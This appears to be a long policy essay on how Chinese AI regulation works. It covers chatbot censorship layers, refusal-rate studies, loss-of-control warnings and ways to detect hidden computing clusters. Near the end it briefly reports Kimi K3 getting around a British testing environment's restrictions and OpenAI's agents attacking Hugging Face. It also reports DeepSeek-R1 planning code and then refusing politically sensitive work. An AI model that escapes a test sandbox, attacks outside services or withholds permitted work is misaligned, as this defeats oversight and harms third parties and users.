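| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to refuse some questions and give approved answers to others | Yes |
| Question filter | Stops a sensitive question before the model answers it | No |
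| Answer filter | Checks the answer and can withdraw it | No |
| Monitoring after launch | Acts against persistent users and responds to official checks | No |

ChinaTalk pointed out in an early article on Chinese chatbots that training a model on a wider range of text makes it more capable but also raises the risk of answers that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, doesn't completely solve this problem, because a fine-tuned model may refuse a question one day and answer it the next. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too unreliable for companies with strict legal duties. The companies therefore add filters like those Chinese search engines and messaging apps have used for years.

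### One question through all the layers

The question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" shows how the layers work together. That June, the Chinese army killed many people while crushing pro-democracy protests in Beijing, and the government has suppressed the subject since.

A Chinese model's information about the events of 1989 depends first on its training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu published in PNAS Nexus, notes that decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese-language text. Developers then remove more. *The party's AI*, a 2025 report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives the example of WanJuan, a dataset that Shanghai AI Laboratory built and filtered to fit "mainstream Chinese values". DeepSeek used it for its image-reading model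 VL2. Much of a Chinese model's information about 1989 probably comes from foreign text.

During fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Developers everywhere do this to make chatbots helpful, and Chinese developers also use it to teach political caution. Engineers who spoke to Initium Media, a Chinese-language news site, compared the work to Whac-a-Mole because they have to keep anticipating new euphemisms. They also have to cover a wide range of questions. In a set of test prompts that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute released in 2024, Ryan and colleagues found "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" listed among the violations of socialist values.

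In the company's own app, though, the service may block a question before it reaches the model. Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, in the simplified characters used on the mainland and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They used the messages between the website and the browser to tell at which stage a service had stopped the exchange. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao all blocked the Tiananmen question at the input stage when it was in Chinese, and did the same with a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June.

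A question that passes this filter can still go unanswered. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's chatbot sometimes searched the web and then stopped without writing anything. In other cases, the model began to answer, but the service withdrew the text. When the researchers asked Qwen in English who the leader of China was, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced its answer with a warning about inappropriate content. The answer contained no criticism of Xi, so his name probably triggered the warning.

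Monitoring continues after the conversation. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot could close a conversation and delete it from the user's history. The national safety standard also tells companies to set rules for users who repeatedly enter prohibited prompts, including temporary account suspension. Officials also check the companies. During a 2025 CAC campaign, the start-up Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of political content. Monitoring can therefore change the data used to train the next model.

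### How often the models refuse

The filters differ a great deal between companies. Ablove and colleagues asked 240 questions, counting each language version separately. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of them at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The researchers counted only blocking from outside the model, so Doubao is not necessarily the least censored of the five. A company has less need of a filter if its model reliably refuses or gives the official account. The differences show that companies have considerable freedom in how they meet the same rules.

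Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics and put them to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations for each model. The questions drew on censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When questioned in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and Z.ai's ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did.

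CEIAS, a Central European research institute, summarises the range for Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. The omission matters because ChatGLM was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The study is also dated, since Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023 and three of their four Chinese models are from that year. DeepSeek's result shows that frequent refusals continued into 2025, but one model is not enough to tell whether they had become more or less common.

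Ryan and colleagues tested how models respond to images, which earlier studies had largely ignored. They asked each model to describe 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, plus a set of control pictures, and to explain the likely context. They compared Qwen3 VL, GLM 4.5V, Ernie 4.5 VL and DeepSeek VL2 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using English and both simplified and traditional Chinese.

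Researchers ran Qwen and GLM in two places, which makes it possible to separate the service's filtering from the model's own refusals. Through Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. On an American company's servers, the same model responded to 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Through Z.ai's own service, GLM responded to none of the images of Party leaders or Uyghur protests (the Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region). On American servers, it responded to nearly everything. Almost all of GLM's refusals therefore came from the service, while some of Qwen's came from the model itself.

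Alibaba's filter also stopped some pictures that had nothing to do with China, apparently because it treats protest itself as sensitive. Qwen responded to only 85% of a control set made up mainly of pictures of protests in other countries, such as Black Lives Matter marches and demonstrations by Indian farmers. On the American servers, it responded to the whole set.

Users in mainland China may get fewer answers than these figures suggest. The researchers could not test services that required a Chinese phone number or business account, so they used the companies' international services.

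### Omissions and slant

A model that rarely refuses can still leave out the most important facts. GLM described the Tiananmen pictures when it ran on American servers, but all four Chinese models tended to avoid words such as "crackdown" and "reform", which ChatGPT and Gemini were more likely to use. Ernie, GLM and Qwen used the language of order and unity instead. Counting words is a crude test, since a model can describe soldiers attacking protesters without using "crackdown". Ryan and colleagues also caution that DeepSeek VL2, a smaller model, may not have recognised what some pictures meant.

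The language of a question can change the answer. In one test, Ernie was shown a photograph of a protest in London by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Its answer in English mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, while its answer in simplified Chinese included a warning to resist "the infiltration of cults". A reader of either answer could think it was an ordinary description of the picture.

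Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time in Chinese, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. However, Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That could be evasion, but weak models also produce false details about people who rarely appear in their training data.

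CAISI, the US government's testing centre, checked whether models agree with the Party's claims. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

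DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims more often than American models did, but still in a small share of its answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filters cannot explain the difference.

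CAISI used a larger set of questions for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* scores each model by the average share of Party talking points it agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores can't be compared with V3.1's because the questions changed, but they show again that an English test can miss most of a model's political slant.

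The slant also appears in answers about foreign affairs. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian analysis in which DeepSeek gave only a vague answer about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, and then said that China had always supported peace and dialogue, though the question didn't call for a statement about China. Such examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

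The percentages above cover models released before 2026, and evidence on newer models is thinner. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that other developers had built from it said that evidence did show internment, so a model's political answers do not always carry over to models built from its downloaded weights.

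### Deliberate censorship or censored sources?

Some of these results would occur even if no company tried to censor its model, because a model trained on censored text learns a censored version of events. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature paper on how Chinese propaganda enters training data. In a case study of China's media, its researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. Fortune notes that American models may also be affected, but that this does not show Beijing deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, using a classifier that could tell censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy.

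Pan and Xu tried to separate this inherited censorship from deliberate restrictions by asking the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese. Models, including the American ones, did refuse somewhat more often in Chinese, but language made much less difference than whether the developer was Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers.

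Pan and Xu also examined 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that Chinese search results covered openly. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers. This counts against the idea that the Chinese models refuse because they are weaker or because Chinese customers want something different, since either would affect their answers to these questions too.

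The low refusal rate of ChatGLM, the one model older than the Interim Measures, also fits the idea that regulation increases refusals. But ChatGLM came from a university laboratory, which may have had other priorities, and a single early model is a weak basis for comparison. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reports more direct evidence in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran the weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter and asked the model to write programs. When told the work was for Falun Gong, R1 refused 45% of the time. Before refusing, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policies, and then planned the program in detail. Its final answer was a one-sentence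 apology.

The model had already worked out how to do the task, so missing knowledge cannot explain that refusal. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its answer, but here it matches the behaviour. DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 to avoid the subject.

Omissions are harder to explain than refusals. When a model leaves the army out of its account of 1989, the developer may have trained it to do so, or its training data may contain few Chinese texts that mention the army. That gap can also be deliberate if the developer removed websites to meet the safety standard. Outsiders would need to see the data before and after filtering to tell these cases apart.

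### Does political tuning make the models worse?

Political training could harm a model's performance on tasks unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's main experiment is the best-known evidence that it does. Its researchers asked R1 to complete 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They tried 121 combinations of details and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model judged how secure each program was.

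When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the programs R1 wrote had security weaknesses. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe weaknesses rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase as almost 50%; in absolute terms, it is about eight more insecure programs in every hundred. References to Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

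The sample size makes the Tibet figure look less certain. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance could easily produce a gap that large in at least one of the 121 combinations. The overall pattern is more convincing because the increases appeared with several subjects the Party considers sensitive.

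The model that judged the programs could also make mistakes. It agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but political words in the code might have biased its judgments. A larger check by people who could not see the customer's identity would help to rule this out.

In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 repeatedly produced sites with severe security flaws, and in one of them anyone could open the administrator's page. Its mistakes on a website for football fans were much less serious. Building a whole website is a more realistic task, but CrowdStrike's post gives few figures for the comparison.

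CrowdStrike does not know the cause and doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for certain groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate these groups' names with bad things, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. In a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require running the same tasks on two copies of the model, one with the political fine-tuning and one without.

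Ordinary benchmarks show no wider damage. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, scored higher for censorship than the original in CAISI's tests, but did better on seven of the eight ability benchmarks in the Kimi evaluation. For example, it solved 45% of the tasks that involved fixing faults in real software, up from 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking, about as censored in Chinese, scored 93% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5. Lawfare notes that even in CrowdStrike's tests, R1 was competitive with Western open models at writing secure code when the prompts contained no added details.

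These results cannot rule out that political tuning reduces a model's general abilities. DeepSeek improved R1 in many other ways between the two versions, and those gains could have hidden a small loss. But any such loss must be small compared with the gains from a few months of ordinary development.

CrowdStrike's findings and the benchmark scores are compatible, because benchmarks rarely mention Tibet or Falun Gong. Political tuning may leave a model's general reasoning almost intact while making it less reliable whenever a sensitive subject appears, even in passing. These subjects can come up unexpectedly. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a slogan about Mao Zedong is carved into the rocks nearby.

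This censorship is a defect in a product for historians, journalists or tourists, but it is a much smaller obstacle to building AGI. Most scientific and engineering work does not involve Chinese politics, and R1 could plan the programs it refused to deliver.

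## Whether regulation holds back frontier research

China's registration rules apply to services for the public, but most of the work that could lead to AGI happens inside laboratories. How much of that work the rules cover depends mainly on the exemption for research and internal use in Article 2 of the Interim Measures.

Officials chose this limit deliberately. Their April 2023 draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text drops the word "develops" and no longer covers companies that serve the public only indirectly. Among law firms, Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services, and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* calls the exemption a "pro-innovation carve-out".

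### What a laboratory can do without registering

The Measures set no limit on training compute. A Chinese company could train the largest model in the world without registering it, as long as the public had no access.

| What the company does | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory | No |
| Has its own staff use the model for coding or research | No |
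| Opens a chatbot to people in mainland China | Yes |
| Sells access to Chinese businesses | Sometimes, depending on the product and the local office |
| Sells access only to customers abroad | Apparently not |
| Publishes the weights | Unclear, but anyone who runs them as a public service in China must register |

The freedom to use a model internally matters most for AGI because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company. DeepSeek, for instance, could use its next model to help its own developers indefinitely without seeking approval from the CAC. A laboratory that kept its best model internal would therefore face less oversight than one that released it to the public.

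The exemption helps companies less if they plan to release their models, because few can afford to train one large model for research and another for the public. If a base model will later power a chatbot, its training data has to meet the rules on lawful sources and prohibited content from the start. Shortly before launch, a company can train the model to refuse political questions, but it cannot easily remove the effects of text the model has already learned from. The data rules therefore affect frontier research at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, though they probably don't harm the models' abilities much.

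Other laws apply to research even if a company never releases the model. Training on personal data requires a legal basis under the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Cybersecurity Law covers the company's networks. China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, come closest to regulating research itself. They require an additional expert review of certain projects, including algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that put safety or health at risk. A large language model might well fall into the first category, but the measures do not limit how capable a model may become.

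### Open weights and foreign customers

The Measures do not define "the public". Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) expected regulators to interpret the term case by case, and warned that a broad interpretation could make it unclear what the research exemption covers. For example, a trial with a few hundred invited users could count as research or as a public service.

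It is also unclear how the Measures apply to open weights. The Measures regulate services that generate content, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. On that reading, Moonshot could have published Kimi K3's weights without registering. But Moonshot and DeepSeek also run public chatbots in China, which they must register anyway, so their releases do not show how the CAC would treat a company that published only weights.

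A service sold only to foreigners is outside the Measures, but Chinese companies often censor such services anyway. Alibaba's international cloud service blocked most of the sensitive pictures in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tests. The company may find it simpler to run one filter everywhere, or it may fear the reaction at home if its model criticises the Party abroad.

### Does regulation show that China is not racing?

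In ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, the Skeptic argued that a country racing to AGI would not hold back its own chatbots. The main example was Baidu's ERNIE Bot, China's first prominent answer to ChatGPT. Baidu demonstrated it in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after the CAC had finished its rules and approved the service. The Skeptic concluded that China was "speed-walking with a leash", and also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, as saying China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismissed such statements as diplomacy and replied that a government can be cautious and still believe in AGI.

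The delay in releasing ERNIE Bot is well documented, but it shows less than the Skeptic suggested. When Baidu demonstrated the chatbot, the Interim Measures did not exist even as a draft. The CAC published a draft in April and the final version in July, which took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened the chatbot to the public about two weeks later. For most of the five and a half months between demonstration and release, Baidu was waiting for officials to write the rules, which no later company has had to do. It might also have needed some of that time to improve the product, and the rules did not stop it from training a better model in the meantime.

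There is much less evidence of delays since then. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that full registration may take up to six months, but outsiders cannot tell how long Alibaba or Moonshot waited for any particular model. There appears to be no documented case of the CAC delaying or stopping a training run. People who say that registration slows frontier research are assuming that delaying a model's launch also delays research.

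The leading companies' release schedules suggest that registration does not slow them much. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. If each had needed a new six-month registration, Moonshot would have had to apply for K3 before K2.6 was out. The number of fully registered services also quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026, but that is weaker evidence because most are not frontier models.

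Chinese models also haven't fallen steadily further behind in the three years since the Measures took effect. Most estimates for 2026 still put them only four to eight months behind, so the rules are unlikely to have slowed research severely. They could still have slowed it slightly, since the gap might have been smaller without them.

A start-up has fewer people to spare than Alibaba for the testing and paperwork that compliance requires. A late launch also means less revenue and fewer conversations with users to learn from. A delay would hurt Z.ai and MiniMax more than DeepSeek, which depends less on sales. Founders complain far more about the shortage of chips than about registration, but it is safer for them to criticise an American export ban than a Chinese regulator.

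The content rules are therefore weak evidence about whether China is racing to reach AGI. China has largely restricted chatbots while leaving laboratories alone. A government could do this if it wanted to reach AGI first while controlling public speech, or if it only wanted a profitable and obedient AI industry. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are better evidence that it is not racing.

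### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have also written about the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. Their most detailed warnings are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of principles and recommendations first published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 version said it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A Reuters article on NDTV traces how the warnings developed.

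In the 2025 version, the CAC added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The September 2026 update focuses more on what AI can already do. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint (2026), the update describes AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive.

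Unlike the Interim Measures, the framework does not bind laboratories. It imposes no fines and does not require a company to prove, before training a larger model, that its current one cannot copy itself. The national standard for registration does not include a test for loss of control either.

The most specific guidance concerns AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters describes these as requirements, but the document's title, as translated by David Cowhig (2026), is "Opinions" on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. In China, opinions are policy guidance that usually needs further rules before officials can penalise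 anyone. The title shows that the agencies wanted to promote agents as well as make them safer.

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". His statement carries more political weight than a technical framework, and officials can cite it when they propose new rules, but it sets no specific requirements for companies. A summary of the speech on Qiushi's website lists four points, with openness and innovation first and safety second. Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, which was clearly aimed at American export controls.

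Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more worried about what people might do with AI. In an essay published on 13 September, he warned of threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. His top concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine.

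For Chen's ministry, such dangers can be a reason to develop AI faster. He called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. According to the Wall Street Journal, Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.ai claimed in August that it had. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to Chinese intelligence, took a similar approach in a Party newspaper in November. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu wanted faster legislation on AI because technology was advancing faster than institutions. He also called for an AI system to watch for threats nationwide.

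The strongest warning appeared in mid-November in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article said that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the Chinese phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the reference to human survival makes the article's concern clear. The article does not call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

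### The response to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow frontier development. Two days later, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival.

This response is weak evidence about whether the ministry takes the risks seriously. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China. Any government would probably have rejected that proposal, even if it privately agreed that AI was becoming dangerous. China also published the latest version of its safety framework on the same day that its spokesman talked of fearmongering.

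Being behind gives Chinese laboratories another reason not to slow down. Some of their engineers told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed remote. Qian suggested in the same article that researchers in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers may become more worried as their own models improve. There are already signs of trouble in China, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British testing environment in August. The commentary on Qiushi's website, however, treated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as proof that the United States neglects safety.

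Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, argued against a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in December. He said development came first and fears should not lead to restrictions on it, according to a Russian news report citing the South China Morning Post. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. This exception could be very large, since many people who worry about AGI expect it to be that kind of system.

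Other Chinese scientists want much more restraint. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, supports stopping the development of superintelligence. In a discussion published by Pekingnology, he said there was no scientific evidence that it could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. This is his own opinion, which no official document has adopted.

The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November did not change what laboratories may do. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what these would be or when negotiations would start. The US treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a rule would limit military use of AI, but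 it would not stop a company from training a more capable model. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss AI safety with Washington, but it has not offered to slow its own companies.

### What the warnings reveal about belief in AGI

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argued that nobody worries about existential risk from AI without believing in transformative AI. The warnings of 2025 and 2026 strengthen this argument. They describe an AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, copies itself and competes with humanity for control, which is at least AGI and closer to what most people call superintelligence. The regulator has kept these warnings in its framework and sharpened them. Similar concerns have since appeared in a speech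 by Xi and in the Party's main theoretical journal, whose editors do not publish talk of human extinction carelessly. On this reading, the leadership now sees AGI as a real prospect and is preparing for it.

On a weaker reading, officials are simply covering every possibility. They can warn of a risk without expecting it to happen, and a long list of AI risks would look incomplete without the one that famous scientists talk about most. Warnings also take little effort. They support China's claim to be a responsible power in global AI governance, and after the attack on Hugging Face they gave Chinese commentators a way to criticise the United States.

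The Party's own publications carry different views of what AI is. In May, Qiushi published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy, that presented faster AI development as a strategic question for China. In June, its website carried a magazine article by Yang Jianlei, who called AI a new "production tool" without consciousness or values of its own and wanted to dispel myths that treat it as a kind of independent mind. A month later, the commentary on the Hugging Face attack said that loss of control was no longer science fiction. Yang's view does not strictly contradict the warnings, since a machine could escape control without being conscious. But the range of views makes it unlikely that the leadership has settled on a doctrine about AGI and told everyone to follow it.

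The weaker reading explains the lack of binding rules better. If the leadership expected an intelligence explosion within a few years, it would be strange to leave the research exemption in place, because the explosion would begin with models that companies use internally. In July, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that improves itself, under the name "Touch High Project". He also promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. That would be several times Z.ai's entire research and development spending in 2025, if its spending in the second half of that year matched the first. No Chinese rule requires Z.ai to spend this money on safety before it starts the project.

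The strong reading can be partly defended against this objection. Governments often see a danger years before they regulate it, and Chinese officials have promised safety standards that would cover AI's whole life cycle. A state trying to catch up may also accept a risk it takes seriously. American companies warn about extinction while building more powerful models, so China's lack of restraint does not rule out belief in the danger.

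The warnings are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state think AI could one day escape human control. They do not show that the leadership expects this soon, and they are not evidence of a programme to build AGI, since a government with the same belief could decide not to build it. Officials would reveal much more if they turned Gao Wen's exception into law, because they would then have to decide whether to let a project like Z.ai's continue.

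## What outsiders can learn about unpublished research

No Chinese rule requires Z.ai to register its project on self-improving AI as long as the public has no access to the results, so the CAC's lists won't show how far the project has got. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, and which signs are useful depends on what someone might be hiding.

A company may have a better model than any it has released, the military may run classified AI systems, and the leadership may have set up a central AGI project without announcing it. A company usually keeps a better model secret only until its next launch, but a central project would have to stay hidden for years. Of the three, only a central project would be strong evidence that the Chinese state is racing to reach AGI first.

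### Company models before release

Scientific papers show which methods a laboratory is trying and who works there, and CSET's study of AGI precursors relied on them. But papers appear months after the work, and companies can leave out whatever gives them an advantage. Searching for the word "AGI" can also mislead, as Qian warned. For example, the Shanghai Innovation Institute announced a system that records how AI agents use software tools and trains the model on those records, but described it in terms of "agentic" ability and the government's AI+ targets.

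Job advertisements can reveal a laboratory before it has published anything. BIGAI was still advertising for staff in early 2021, shortly before the Institute of Automation and its partners announced their general AI platform in Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues therefore think work on the platform probably began before BIGAI existed. However, an advertisement only shows what an employer hopes to do, and a secret project would recruit privately.

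Company filings are more reliable because false accounts can have legal consequences. Filings can also reveal information about a company that publishes no accounts, as when Baptista worked out DeepSeek's valuation from a luggage maker's filing. But accounts rarely give figures for individual models, so a jump in Alibaba's computing costs could come from a secret training run or from more cloud customers.

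These signs don't show how good an unreleased model is, but a company's release schedule gives a rough idea. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only three months after K2.6, so its best internal model in the meantime was probably about one generation ahead of its public one. A company that stopped releasing models but kept hiring and buying chips would be more worrying, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing.

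### What the military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, advertises many purchases openly because it wants bids from companies that have not worked with it before. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some are very specific, such as one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media.

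These notices show what military units want, which may differ from what they have. Most of the notices have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the projects are experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but their collection excludes classified documents, so it would miss the most sensitive programmes. The study is also hard for other researchers to check, because it does not cite the notices individually and they are no longer online.

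Contract awards are better evidence that the PLA bought something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related awards in the same two years, spread across 1,560 organisations. That looks like a military trying out many tools, though the PLA would probably not advertise contracts for a secret central project.

The PLA also wants to use commercial language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick write that, to the best of their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The requests support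 this, since a military with a better model of its own would need DeepSeek's less. But an ordinary unit might not have access to a secret model, or know it existed.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, all sixteen together would take about 48 years to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware, but they could not tell how much the PLA uses. They also argue for tighter chip controls, which may have influenced their choice of examples.

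Patents can show which technologies military institutes are working with, though a patent can also describe an idea that nobody ever put into practice. Reuters reviewed patents and procurement notices and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen for a report on the military's use of DeepSeek.

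### Signs of a central project

A central project would need chips, so one way to look for it is to count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If these chips were as powerful as H100s on average, a million would be half of Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole of China.

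Smuggling cases can show that chips are getting past the export controls, but not whether the buyers use them to train a secret model or to run shopping apps. An exact count of the smuggled chips would not show this either, and Epoch AI's estimate covers a very wide range.

A large computing cluster's electricity use is harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Grid records could therefore reveal a large cluster, but a smelter can use as much power, and a secret project could generate its own with reactors as powerful as those on some aircraft carriers.

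Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat, but not what the computers are doing. Hannas and colleagues include a Baidu Maps image of two neighbouring computing centres in Wuhan. Their information about the centres' capacity and customers comes mainly from officials and local newspapers, which had good reason to publicise them. Analysts studying a secret site would not have those sources.

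*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with inspections and supplier records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. But foreign inspectors cannot enter Chinese sites without an agreement, and the paper accepts that these methods would struggle to find a well-guarded hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater centre for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. It would be much easier to hide a data centre in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff coming and going would attract little attention.

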